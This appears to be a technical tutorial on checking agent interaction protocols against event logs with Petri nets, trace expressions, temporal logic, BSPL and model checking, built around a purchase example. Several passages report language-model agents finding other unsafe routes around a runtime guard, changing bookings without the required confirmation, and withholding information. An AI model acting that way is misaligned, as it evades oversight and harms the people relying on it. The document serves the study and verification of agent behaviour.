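# Checking agent interaction protocols against event logs with process mining and model checking

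## What it means to check agents against a protocol

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that choose their own actions and get work done by sending messages to each other or to people. Designers usually write an interaction protocol, a set of rules for which messages agents may or must exchange, in what order and with what content. Checking agents against a protocol means comparing the messages they actually sent with those rules. This problem dates back to the agent platforms of the early 2000s, but it has become harder now that many agents use a language model to produce their next message, because such an agent may act differently each time it meets the same situation.

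In a purchase protocol, for example, a Buyer sends a Seller a request for an item, and the Seller replies with a quote that names a price. The Buyer then sends either a reject, which ends the conversation, or an accept. After an accept, the Seller sends the goods and the Buyer sends the payment, in either order, and the conversation ends once both have done so. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) compares five protocol languages using close variants of this example, including one that requires delivery before payment and one that allows either order.

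Buyer and Seller are roles. A role is a part in the protocol together with the messages that go with it, and an agent is the program that plays the part. One agent can play several roles (a wholesaler's agent sells to shops and buys from factories), and several agents can play the same role. Chopra and colleagues also require that the messages an agent has sent and received be enough to decide whether it may send a given message. The decision cannot depend on the agent's private beliefs or on events it could not observe. A checker that has the messages therefore does not need access to the agent's internals. This is useful for language-model agents, whose weights contain no readable program for choosing the next message.

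### A small log

Suppose one Seller agent, s1, deals with two Buyer agents, b1 and b2, on the same morning.

| Time | Case | Sender | Receiver | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | order-1 | b1 | s1 | request |
| 10:01 | order-2 | b2 | s1 | request |
| 10:03 | order-1 | s1 | b1 | quote |
| 10:04 | order-2 | b2 | s1 | accept |
| 10:06 | order-1 | b1 | s1 | accept |
| 10:07 | order-2 | s1 | b2 | goods |
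| 10:09 | order-1 | b1 | s1 | payment |
| 10:11 | order-2 | b2 | s1 | payment |
| 10:12 | order-1 | s1 | b1 | goods |

This is an event log, a record in which each row is one event. As van der Aalst explains in *Process Mining*, most process-mining tools need at least three facts about each event: the case it belongs to, the activity, and the time. A case is one run of the process, here one conversation between a Buyer and a Seller. In one of the protocol languages that Chopra and colleagues compare, every message carries a key, such as an order number, that ties it to one enactment of the protocol, the equivalent of a case. If the log includes that number, a program can separate the interleaved conversations.

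A trace is the sequence of events in one case. The trace of order-1 is request, quote, accept, payment, goods, and it conforms to the protocol. The trace of order-2 is request, accept, goods, payment. It lacks the quote, so b2 accepted without being given a price.

A check on outcomes alone would pass both orders, since in each the goods went out and the money came in. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent that answers questions about code. Two runs from identical prompts end in the same correct answer, but the agent searched and read the files first in one run and looked up nothing in the other. When the procedure itself matters, as it does for a medical agent that must check for contraindications, only the trace shows whether the agent followed it.

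### The protocol as a Petri net

To compare a trace with the protocol, a program needs the protocol in an exact form. One common choice is a Petri net, a diagram in which arrows join two kinds of node, places (usually circles) and transitions (usually squares). Transitions stand for activities. Places can hold tokens, and the distribution of tokens over the places, called the marking, is the state of the process. Under the firing rule, a transition may fire when every place with an arrow into it holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place its own arrows lead to.

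The net for the purchase protocol begins with a single token in a place called start. The transition request moves that token to p1, and quote moves it from p1 to p2. Two transitions, reject and accept, have arrows from p2. Reject moves the token to the place called end, while accept removes it and puts one token in p3 and another in p4. Only one of the two can fire because both use the single token in p2. This is how a Petri net expresses a choice.

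After an accept, goods moves a token from p3 to p5, and payment moves a token from p4 to p6. Neither depends on the other, so they can occur in either order. Once both have occurred, a final transition closes the conversation by taking the tokens from p5 and p6 and putting one in end. This transition is silent, meaning that it corresponds to no message and leaves no event in the log.

A net of this shape, with one source place, one sink place and every node on some path between them, is a workflow net. Mecheraoui, Carrasquel and Lomazova (2020), in *Compositional Conformance Checking of Nested Petri Nets and Event Logs*, use workflow nets to model the individual agents in a multi-agent system. A complete run starts with the token in the source and finishes with a token in the sink. The purchase net can reach eight different markings, and it has exactly three complete runs if one counts only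 the visible activities:

- request, quote, reject
- request, quote, accept, goods, payment
- request, quote, accept, payment, goods

The trace of order-1 is the last of these. The trace of order-2 fails at its second event, because after the request the only token is in p1 and accept needs one in p2. This shows a violation, but measuring its size (fitness) and finding the smallest repair (an alignment) require further methods.

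This net covers only the order of messages, so it would accept a conversation in which the Seller quotes 20 euros and the Buyer pays 2. To rule that out, the designer has to add conditions on content, either as data attached to the tokens or as separate rules, some of them in temporal logic.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

"Verifying the agents" can mean at least four things, and a good result on one may be very weak evidence about the others.

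| Task | Input | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A formal model of the protocol or the agents, and a property | Every run of the model |
| Monitoring | A rule, and the events of a run as they arrive | The run so far |
| Conformance checking | A finished event log, and a model or rule set | The cases in the log |
| Process discovery | An event log alone | No verdict; the output is a model of the recorded behaviour |

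Model checking belongs to the design stage. For the purchase net, a program can visit all eight markings and confirm that no run contains an accept without an earlier quote. This proves the property for the net but not for b2, which departed from the net in order-2. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, point out that an implementation can differ from its model and that realistic systems often have huge state spaces. They thought it next to impossible to analyse systems of autonomous agents acting under contracts before those systems run.

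Monitoring needs only the events, not a model of the agents. Leucker and Schallhart allow a monitor to give a verdict of true, false or inconclusive. They require the verdict to stay inconclusive while some continuation of the run could still change the answer, and to become true or false as soon as none could. In order-2, the verdict becomes false at 10:04, when b2 sends the accept, three minutes before the goods leave. In order-1, the verdict is still inconclusive at 10:09 because the Buyer has paid and the goods have not gone out but may still do so.

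A conformance check on the finished log can settle that last kind of case. If the finished log shows a payment for order-1 but no goods, the Seller broke the protocol. Elkoussy and Perez split the checks this way in their system for language-model agents. They check each proposed tool call against the rules that a partial trace can break, and they check rules of the form "this must happen eventually" after the run ends. Someone still has to decide when a case counts as finished, and a conformance check covers only recorded events.

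The *Process Mining Manifesto*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues, defines conformance checking as taking a log and a model and returning diagnostics, and discovery as taking a log and returning a model. A discovered model describes what the agents did, so using it as the standard for later checks can turn a violation into a rule. For example, a discovery algorithm that reproduces every trace in the small log above would produce a net that lets a Buyer accept without a quote, and order-2 would fit that net perfectly. Van der Aalst also warns that a log holds only examples of behaviour, so a legitimate path may be missing from it and later be treated as a violation. The protocol allows a reject, for instance, but none appears in the small log.

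Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, sort 38 studies of language-model agents partly by whether the check comes before, during or after execution. These stages correspond roughly to model checking, monitoring and conformance checking. They judge run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. In one study they cite, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Although this is only one study, it is a good reason to keep verdicts on single messages separate from verdicts on whole conversations.

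### Two research communities

Agent researchers and process-mining researchers mostly worked on these problems separately. Process mining began in the late 1990s as a way to study business processes using records kept by company software. In *Analysis of Multi-Agent Interactions with Process Mining Techniques*, Cabac, Knaak and colleagues (2006) remarked that hardly anyone had combined process mining with multi-agent models, and attributed this to the lack of a common conceptual background. They proposed using Petri nets to connect the two.

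The gap closed slowly, and in 2020 Mecheraoui and colleagues still found that conformance checking fell short on large logs from complex multi-agent systems. In *Agent Miner* (2022), Tour, Polyvyanyy and colleagues observed that existing discovery algorithms mostly modelled the order of activities, and offered one that models the agents and their interactions. Agent researchers meanwhile had their own line of work on monitors. *RV4JaCa* (2022) brings run-time checks of interaction protocols to the agent platform JaCaMo. It builds on earlier monitors that express a protocol as a trace expression, a formula that represents a set of allowed traces.

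Work on language-model agents has brought the two lines of research somewhat closer. Elkoussy and Perez take their rule language partly from DECLARE, a process-mining notation. But the two lines are still separate. The eight main search strings used for the survey by Dantas and colleagues include model checking, temporal logic and runtime verification, but not process mining or conformance checking.

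### Why one clean trace is weak evidence

A conventional program does the same thing whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so if it followed the protocol once, it will follow it again on that path. A language-model agent usually samples its next message from a probability distribution, so a trace without violations shows only that following the protocol is one possible outcome. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes how a test may therefore pass in one run and fail in another, even though nobody has changed the system.

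*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Depending on the model, ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of tool calls. The contents of the calls varied more than their order. That extra variation did not predict failure in these tasks, but in a purchase, where the payment has to match the quote, it could well violate the protocol. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may vary less.

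Variation is harmless if the protocol allows every variant, as when goods and payment can come in either order. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) measured actual violations on airline customer-service tasks in which the agent had to obtain a "yes" before changing anything, while simulated customers pressed it to skip that step. An agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 made changes without the "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, so a reviewer who inspected one run at random would have had a 77% chance of finding nothing wrong. Rarer faults take more runs to find. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) calculate that it takes more than 298 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that occurs in 1% of runs.

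A single bad trace does prove, however, that the agent can break the rule. Some methods can also work despite the agent's randomness. Sikaroudi also tested an agent that could use only the tools allowed in the protocol's current state, and it made no unconfirmed changes, with no significant loss in task success.

Checking whether agents follow the purchase protocol raises several questions. How should the designer write the protocol so that a log can violate it, and is the design sound before any agent runs? What do the agents have to record? How far does each trace depart from the rules, and who can measure this when different organisations hold different parts of the log? If the agents follow a different protocol in practice, what is it? If agents act at random, how often will they break the rules, and how many runs does it take to find out?

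## Writing a protocol that a log can violate

A checker that reads only messages can enforce only rules about messages, such as "The Buyer must not accept before it has received a quote." It cannot enforce "The Seller must believe that the item is in stock when it quotes," because an honest Seller and a bluffing one can leave the same log. If a requirement can hold in one run and fail in another while both leave the same log, no program can decide from the log whether it was met. For checking purposes, a protocol is therefore a set of permitted traces, and a requirement that does not change that set has no effect on the check.

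This may sound obvious, but the best-known early standard for agent messages did not meet the condition.

### Messages defined by beliefs

An agent communication language gives every message a type, such as "inform" or "request", as well as content. FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, published a library of these types with an annex that formally defines them in terms of the sender's state of mind. For example, an agent that informs another of something must believe it and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it.

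Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine that an agent conforms to a definition of this kind. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, restates the argument. "The sender believes what it says" is a constraint on the sending program, and therefore a specification. Testing conformance is then ordinary program verification, which means proving that the program satisfies the specification. But FIPA states its specification in a logic of beliefs and intentions, and nobody knew how to work out which beliefs and intentions a given program has. Without that, even an observer with the complete source code could not begin the proof.

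Wooldridge's remedy was to replace belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. Two states of the whole system look alike to an agent if its own memory and its place in its program are the same in both. The agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every state that looks like the current one:

K<sub>i</sub>φ holds in state g exactly when φ holds in every state g′ such that g ~<sub>i</sub> g′

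An "inform" is then legitimate if the sender knows the content in this sense, and someone with the program can try to prove that the sender does whenever it sends one. The definition is precise but doesn't help an observer who has only the log, because the log doesn't contain the agents' internal states. For a language-model agent, the proof would also have to account for the model's weights.

Vieira, Moreira and colleagues took a different approach in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*. They defined the effect of messages for one programming language, AgentSpeak, in which an agent's beliefs are explicit entries in its program state. This determines what an AgentSpeak agent believes, but a Buyer has no guarantee that the Seller was written in AgentSpeak. Asking a language-model agent whether it believed its own quote doesn't help either, because its answer is just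 another message.

Other critics concluded in 1998 that the meaning of a message should be public from the start. Someone who makes the winning bid at an auction owes the price, whatever they privately intended. In the purchase protocol, a quote can likewise mean that the Seller must supply the goods at that price if the Buyer accepts, and an accept can mean that the Buyer owes the quoted price in return for the goods. Agent researchers call these obligations commitments and have their own rules for tracking them. The log shows when the Buyer's obligation begins and whether a payment meets it. If there is a deadline, the log also shows when the Buyer has broken the obligation.

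Public meanings also permit some harmless messages that the mental-state definitions rule out. For example, the Buyer might close a negotiation by writing "so the price is 20 euros". The Buyer knows the Seller already believes this, so the strict mental-state definition of "inform" doesn't allow the message.

The designer can no longer require agents to be sincere. A Seller that quotes for an item it knows it doesn't have breaks no public rule until the goods fail to arrive. To catch this earlier, the designer has to make the quote include something checkable, such as a stock reservation number.

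### Fixing the order of messages

The most familiar way to write a protocol is to draw it. In a sequence diagram, each role is a vertical line, each message is an arrow between lines, and time runs down the page. A plain diagram of a purchase shows a single order, such as request, quote, accept, goods, payment, so it forbids the Buyer to pay before the goods are sent. The Petri net for the purchase protocol allows goods and payment in either order and has a branch for the reject message.

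A trace expression is a formula that does the same job and that a monitor can run directly. In *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2016) build these formulas from the following parts:

- ε is the empty trace.
- a : T is an event of type a followed by a trace of T.
- T · U is a trace of T followed by a trace of U.
- T ∨ U is a trace of either one.
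- T ∧ U is a trace that belongs to both.
- T | U is a trace of T interleaved in any way with a trace of U.

The purchase protocol fits on one line:

```
request : quote : ( (reject : ε) ∨ (accept : ((goods : ε) | (payment : ε))) )
```

This formula has the same three complete traces as the Petri net. The monitor checks that each event matches something the formula allows next, then replaces the formula with what remains of it. In order-2, the case in which b2 accepted without a quote, the formula left after the request begins with "quote", so the accept does not match and the monitor reports a violation. In order-1, the formula left after the payment is (goods : ε) | ε. The monitor has reported no violation so far, but the conversation may not stop there, because the remaining formula does not allow the empty trace.

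The usual alternative is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences with operators such as G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). W is a weaker form of until that does not require the awaited event to ever happen. The rule that order-2 broke is (¬accept) W quote, which means that an accept must not occur unless a quote has come first.

Ancona and colleagues prove that trace expressions can state every rule that an LTL monitor can check, and some that it cannot. The difference lies in counting. Suppose a Buyer may send any number of requests in a row and the Seller must then send exactly as many quotes. A trace expression can refer to itself, so one line is enough:

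```
T = ε ∨ ( request : (T · (quote : ε)) )
```

Every request adds one quote to the end of what must follow. LTL cannot express this rule because the monitor for an LTL formula has a fixed number of states. If a trace contains more requests than the monitor has states, two different request counts must leave it in the same state. The monitor then treats both counts the same way, although they require different numbers of quotes. A trace expression can also use ∧ to require equal numbers of requests, quotes and replies.

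This advantage holds only for run-time checking, where a verdict can stay inconclusive. On infinite traces, each notation can express properties that the other cannot. LTL can require that a payment eventually occurs, which excludes an endless run without one. A trace expression that allows waits of every finite length must also allow an endless wait. This difference matters little in practice, since no monitor reaches the end of an endless run. The extra power of trace expressions is also useless for a single purchase, which has only three complete traces, and begins to matter when the number of matching messages has no fixed limit.

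In more everyday use, the ∧ operator lets a designer write several small rules and require all of them at once, with a filter that makes each rule ignore irrelevant events. For a protocol in which several kinds of message alternate with their acknowledgements, Ancona and colleagues found that using ∧ and the filter makes the formula grow in proportion to the number of message kinds rather than exponentially.

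None of these formulas yet links the payment to the quote. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2017), in *Parametric Runtime Verification of Multiagent Systems*, added variables for this purpose:

```
< P ; request : quote(P) : ( (reject : ε) ∨ (accept : ((goods : ε) | (payment(P) : ε))) ) >
```

When a quote for 20 euros arrives, the monitor replaces every P in the formula with 20, so a payment of 2 no longer matches. The test case was an auction in which every new price had to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. Checking time grew in proportion to trace length times the number of bidders, and the monitor handled 500 bidders on JADE, a widely used agent platform. Beyond that, it began to report violations that no agent had committed, because JADE could no longer deliver messages in the order the agents had sent them.

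### Saying what a sender must know

BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, avoids that problem by not specifying the order of messages. A BSPL protocol lists the messages and marks each item of information in them as "in", "out" or "nil". "In" means the sender must already know the value from messages it has sent or received. "Out" means the sender must not know the value yet and sets it with this message. "Nil" means the sender must not know the value and does not set it. One or more items serve as the key, which identifies the conversation, and each item can have only one value within a conversation.

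Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, give a short purchase protocol in BSPL that ends when the Buyer buys or rejects. With goods and payment added, and with the message names of the worked example, it could look like this:

```
Purchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out order key, out product, out price, out decision,
             out shipment, out receipt

  Buyer -> Seller: request[out order key, out product]
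  Seller -> Buyer: quote[in order key, in product, out price]
  Buyer -> Seller: accept[in order key, in product, in price,
                          out decision, out address]
  Buyer -> Seller: reject[in order key, in price,
                          out decision, out shipment, out receipt]
  Seller -> Buyer: goods[in order key, in product, in address, out shipment]
  Buyer -> Seller: payment[in order key, in price, in address, out receipt]
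}
```

The quote must come before the accept, although no line specifies that order, because the accept needs a price and only a quote can set one. b2's accept in order-2 is therefore illegal. The Buyer cannot both accept and reject, because each would set "decision". Goods and payment both need an address, which only an accept supplies, so neither can follow a reject. A payment of 2 euros after a quote of 20 is also illegal, because it would give "price" a second value.

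Now suppose the Buyer sends the accept and then the payment, and the network delivers the payment first. The payment message contains the address, so the Seller knows everything it needs to ship, and it does. The late accept arrives afterwards. The Seller's log reads:

request, quote, payment, goods, accept

The Petri net rejects this trace at its third event, and so would any diagram that puts the accept before the payment. Under BSPL, no agent has broken the protocol, because the rules apply to sending messages and each sender had the information it needed when it sent. The Buyer's log of the same conversation shows the accept before the payment. Christie and colleagues can therefore run their agents over UDP, a basic internet service that may lose or reorder messages.

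Because of this freedom, a BSPL checker needs a record of what each agent had sent and received when it sent each message. One merged list with a single time per message does not provide this. BSPL also specifies what an agent may send but does not require it to send anything. If the Seller ships and the Buyer never pays, the conversation stays incomplete because "receipt" has no value, yet no message breaks a rule. To make late payment a violation, the designer has to add a deadline or an obligation.

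The notations agree on the first of these four cases and differ on the other three:

| Case | Petri net or plain trace expression | Trace expression with variables | BSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept without a quote | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Quote of 20 euros, payment of 2 | Accepted | Violation | Violation |
| Payment reaches the Seller before the accept | Violation | Violation | Accepted |
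| Goods sent, no payment when the case closes | Violation | Violation | Incomplete, but no illegal message |

An order-based notation is simpler for agents that run on one platform with reliable delivery, and it catches the missing payment. BSPL seems the better choice when the Buyer and Seller belong to different firms, because a false alarm about message order could turn into a dispute.

A BSPL protocol can also prevent violations. In Kiko, a way of programming agents, a component called an adapter determines which messages the agent may currently send and offers them as partly filled forms. The agent's own code picks a form and fills in the "out" values. If it tries to buy and reject in the same conversation, the adapter sends neither message. Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way always comply and can still produce every conversation the protocol allows. The proof doesn't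 depend on how the agent chooses, so it should carry over to a language model that picks forms at random. The restricted agent in Sikaroudi's airline tests, which could use only the tools allowed in the current state, worked similarly. However, an adapter can't stop the agent from accepting a bad price.

### What A2A and MCP leave open

The two best-known protocols for language-model agents are MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects an agent to tools and data, and A2A (Agent2Agent), which connects agents to each other. MCP specifies how an agent lists a server's tools, how it calls one, and what form the arguments take. A2A specifies the format of messages and the states of a task, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. Neither is an interaction protocol in the sense of the purchase example.

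Order-2 could pass through A2A without an error. Every message would be well formed and the task would move from "working" to "completed", because A2A has no rule that an accept needs a quote. Other agent protocols also lack such rules. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols by who the agent communicates with, what a message can carry, whether the session keeps its state, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message formats are. None of these categories covers the required order of business messages, and the paper lists policy enforcement among the open gaps. Two of the nine protocols even let agents negotiate the message format at run time, so a checker would have to determine what a message means before checking whether it was allowed.

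These protocols supply identifiers and a regular format, which makes the log easier to read. But the business rules have to come from somewhere else, and often they exist only in the prompt, as instructions such as "Never accept an offer before you have received a written quote."

### From a prompt to a formula

A person or a program has to turn that sentence into a checkable rule. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) uses VLTL-Bench, a set of English rules about a warehouse, a rescue operation and traffic lights, to measure how well programs do this. The paper splits the job into steps. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe events with placeholders, which gives "never prop1 before prop2". Translation turns the lifted sentence into LTL. Grounding connects each placeholder to a named event in the system, such as "accept".

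The best system, NL2TL, translated 100% of the already lifted sentences correctly on all three sets. End to end, it got 40% of the traffic rules, 46% of the rescue rules and 54% of the warehouse rules wrong. The other two systems got 62% to 74% wrong. One of them, NL2LTL, mistranslated more than half of the sentences even when they were already lifted, but nearly all of NL2TL's errors came from grounding. In the warehouse set, a program had to match "long chair" to the object named "bench", and the best attempt matched every phrase correctly in only 13% of the rules.

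The true error rate may be even higher. The whole-chain figures are almost identical to those from a more lenient test, which a formula passes if it gives the right verdict on one good trace and one bad trace. A wrong formula can do that by luck. However, the models used for lifting and grounding were small and are now old (the newest was GPT-4.1-mini), and current ones probably do much better. The purchase protocol also has only six activity names to match, although "confirm the order" could still refer to the quote, the accept or the payment.

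VLTL-Bench has only 43 sentence patterns, so high scores on it may not carry over to rules with more complex structure. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a generator for testing translation beyond hand-written patterns. It varies both the vocabulary and the structure of the formulas, which can draw on up to ten distinct events.

The paired traces are worth copying. For each rule in the prompt, the designer can write one trace that keeps it and one that breaks it, and run the translated formula on both. Suppose a model translates the rule about quotes as G(quote → F accept), which means every quote must eventually lead to an accept. Order-1 satisfies this formula, but so does order-2, which contains no quote. Since order-2 breaks the rule, the designer can see that the translation is wrong. Both traces are necessary because a formula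 can give the right verdict on one and the wrong verdict on the other. On the rescue rules, NL2TL's formulas gave the right verdict on 75% of the good traces and 79% of the bad ones, but on both traces of a pair only 54% of the time.

### Which failures deserve a rule

Nobody can write a rule for every possible failure, so it helps to know which ones are common. In 2025 researchers at UC Berkeley published MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail. For each one, the table gives an example from a purchase and its share of all recorded failures in MAST's revised version. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the same shares. The table also sorts the failures by what a log of messages can show, a grouping made for this reference and not part of MAST.

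| Failure mode | Share | Example in a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible in who sends what, and when** | **46.2%** | |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | The Seller sends the same quote twice |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | The Buyer keeps ordering after the deal is closed |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | A required inspection message is missing |
| Premature termination | 6.2% | The conversation stops after the accept |
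| Conversation reset | 2.2% | A second request appears in the same case |
| Disobey role specification | 1.5% | The Buyer issues a quote |
| **Visible only in message content** | **30.7%** | |
| Disobey task specification | 11.8% | The Buyer orders white paper, not the blue it was told to buy |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | The messages drift to products nobody needs |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The Seller quotes although the request gives no size |
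| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | The goods message names the wrong item |
| Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | The Buyer pays 2 euros after a quote of 20 |
| **Not visible in any log of messages** | **23.1%** | |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | The Buyer concludes that the price is too high, then accepts |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The Buyer confirms that damaged goods are fine |
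| Information withholding | 0.8% | The Seller knows of a delay and keeps quiet |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, an inspection that covers half the goods is incomplete verification, but only the content of the message would show it. "Not visible" means not visible in the messages between agents. Someone who can read an agent's written reasoning may well notice that it contradicts the agent's actions, but a trading partner will rarely have that access.

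The shares are also rough. They have changed between revisions of MAST, so *Maat* (2026), which describes a system of fixed checks on the work that language-model agents hand to each other, omits them. They also come from teams that share a workspace and an orchestrator (a program that directs all the agents). According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. That claim seems a little strong, since a Seller could lose track of its own notes and quote twice. If it is right, though, the share of the remaining failures that show in message order drops from 46% to about 36%. The paper's taxonomy also includes failures that MAST lacks, such as never discovering that another agent had the needed capability. The log contains no event for a message that no agent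 thought to send.

Rules about order and sender are still the place to start, because they cover the largest group, are easy to check, and are mostly in the purchase protocol already. The next step is the content rules that compare one message with another, for example by checking the price in the payment against the price in the quote. It is harder to check whether the Buyer ordered what its owner wanted, because the log must also contain the owner's instruction.

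Incorrect verification needs more attention than the 9.1% figure alone would justify. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compared failed and successful runs of agents that carry out investigations, and found that this failure distinguished them better than any other. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, it occurred in 83% of failed runs and 43% of successful ones. A rule that only requires an inspection would pass every run with this failure, because the agent did inspect something but got it wrong.

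A designer can make part of this checkable by requiring evidence. If the inspection message must list the item number and the quantity received, a program can compare both with the order. *Maat* detects withheld information in a similar way, by checking that all required fields are present. An agent can still invent a number, which will look correct until someone compares it with the warehouse's own records.

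## Model checking the protocol and the agents before they run

A protocol can be faulty even when every rule in it looks sensible, and agents that follow it perfectly may get stuck. Model checking finds such faults at the design stage. A model checker is a program that takes a formal model and a property and works through every state the model can reach. It reports either that the property holds or a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. The designer can replay that run step by step to find the fault.

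### The eight states of a purchase

The Petri net for the purchase protocol can reach eight markings, which are its states:

| State | Tokens in | Situation | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | Nothing sent | request → 2 |
| 2 | p1 | Buyer has asked | quote → 3 |
| 3 | p2 | Seller has quoted | reject → 8, accept → 4 |
| 4 | p3, p4 | Buyer has accepted | goods → 5, payment → 6 |
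| 5 | p5, p4 | Goods sent, payment due | payment → 7 |
| 6 | p3, p6 | Payment sent, goods due | goods → 7 |
| 7 | p5, p6 | Both sent | silent closing step → 8 |
| 8 | end | Conversation closed | none |

To find these states, the checker starts in state 1, fires every transition that can fire there, and puts each new state on a list. It does the same for every state on the list until no transition leads to a new state.

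Suppose the first property is that payment never precedes acceptance, or (¬payment) W accept in LTL. A marking alone doesn't always show whether accept has fired, since state 8 follows both a reject and a completed purchase. The checker therefore records this alongside each state. The search now finds nine combinations, because state 8 occurs both with and without an earlier accept. Payment can fire only in states 4 and 5, which are reached only after accept, so the property holds in every run.

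The second property is that every accepted order can be completed. LTL cannot express this "can", because an LTL formula describes one run at a time. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the whole tree of possible continuations, and is therefore a branching-time logic:

AG(accepted → EF closed)

AG means "in every state on every path", and EF means "on some path, eventually". The checker works backward from state 8. States 3 and 7 lead there in one step, states 2, 5 and 6 in two, and states 1 and 4 in three. Every state that follows an accept can therefore reach state 8, so the property holds. The net has no reject after an accept, so an accepted order closes only after both the goods and the payment have gone out.

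No event log can violate this second property, because a log records only the path the agents took, not the other paths that were open. The property also doesn't guarantee that anyone will complete the order. A Buyer that never pays can stay in state 5 forever without violating the property, because the path to completion is still open.

### How a fault shows up

If the designer draws the arrow to p4 from the quote instead of the accept, payment can fire as soon as the Seller has quoted. The checker then reports the run "request, quote, payment".

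A less obvious fault arises when the Seller's firm adds a rule allowing no goods before payment and the Buyer's firm adds one allowing no payment before goods. Either rule alone is harmless, but with both, nothing can fire in state 4. The forward search finds only five states, and the backward search from state 8 never reaches state 4. The counterexample is "request, quote, accept", after which both sides wait forever.

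The first property still holds in this broken protocol, but only because nobody ever pays. A designer who checked only for forbidden events would have approved a protocol in which no purchase can succeed.

### Ten conversations at once

Each conversation can be in any of eight states, so a Seller with ten independent conversations open has 8<sup>10</sup>, or 1,073,741,824, possible joint states. Every further conversation multiplies that number by eight, which is known as the state explosion problem.

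Symbolic methods reduce the work by handling sets of states instead of single states. Three bits are enough to number the eight states of a purchase, so thirty bits describe ten purchases. The statement "the first conversation is closed" fixes three of those bits and so covers 134,217,728 joint states. Checkers store such statements as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test the bits in a fixed order and keep identical parts only once. The backward search can then add a whole set of earlier states in one operation. El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time* that the checker finally tests whether the resulting set contains all the initial states, and that the diagrams ease the state explosion but don't eliminate it.

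Abstraction makes the model itself smaller. If the ten conversations share nothing, the designer can check a property of one purchase using only that purchase's eight states. But if the Seller has a single item left, a sale in one conversation blocks delivery in the others. The designer can replace the other nine conversations with one bit, "item available", which may switch to "gone" at any moment. This model has at most 16 states and yields a new counterexample: request, quote, accept, item gone. The designer still has to confirm that this sequence can happen in the full system, because the bit may switch when no real Buyer would take the item. The sequence can happen whenever the Seller quotes its last item to two Buyers.

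An abstraction of this kind only adds runs, so a rule that holds in every run of the small model also holds in every run of the large one. "Can be completed" is not guaranteed to carry over, because the path to completion might be one of the added runs. An abstraction can also leave out too much. The purchase net treats sending and receiving as one event, so checking it can't show what happens when a payment arrives before an accept that was sent earlier.

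### Commitments, knowledge and strategy

Agent researchers applied these methods to protocols whose messages create commitments, such as the Buyer's obligation to pay after an accept. Venkatraman and Singh's *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999) expressed such protocols in CTL. Its example was a fish market in which the auctioneer raises or lowers the price until exactly one bidder says yes. Later projects mostly translated commitments into ordinary variables or processes for existing checkers. El Menshawy and colleagues objected that these translations are error-prone and lose part of what a commitment means. They added operators to CTL for a commitment, its fulfilment and its violation, and built them into MCMAS, a symbolic model checker for multi-agent systems.

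They tested the result on NetBill, a protocol for selling cheap digital goods. The merchant delivers the goods first, but in encrypted form, and the customer gets the key only after sending a signed payment order.

| Customer–merchant pairs | Reachable states | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.6 MB | under 0.01 s |
| 5 | 11,545 | 16.9 MB | 1 s |
| 8 | about 6 million | 56.3 MB | 29 s |
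| 10 | about 460 million | 153 MB | 1,128 s |

By the end, each extra pair multiplied the number of states by almost nine, while memory use grew only 18-fold over the whole series. All the properties held, including one that a run exists in which the customer violates its commitment to pay. A protocol can therefore pass every check and still allow the customer not to pay.

MCMAS describes each agent by its local states, its actions, the actions it may take in each local state, and how its local state changes. This lets a designer ask what an agent knows, in Wooldridge's sense of what is true in every state that looks the same to it. For the purchase, one could check that a Seller always knows about the accept when it ships:

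AG(goods → K<sub>Seller</sub> accepted)

If messages can get lost, the Buyer may send an accept and not know whether the Seller received it. Checking what the Buyer knows would reveal this.

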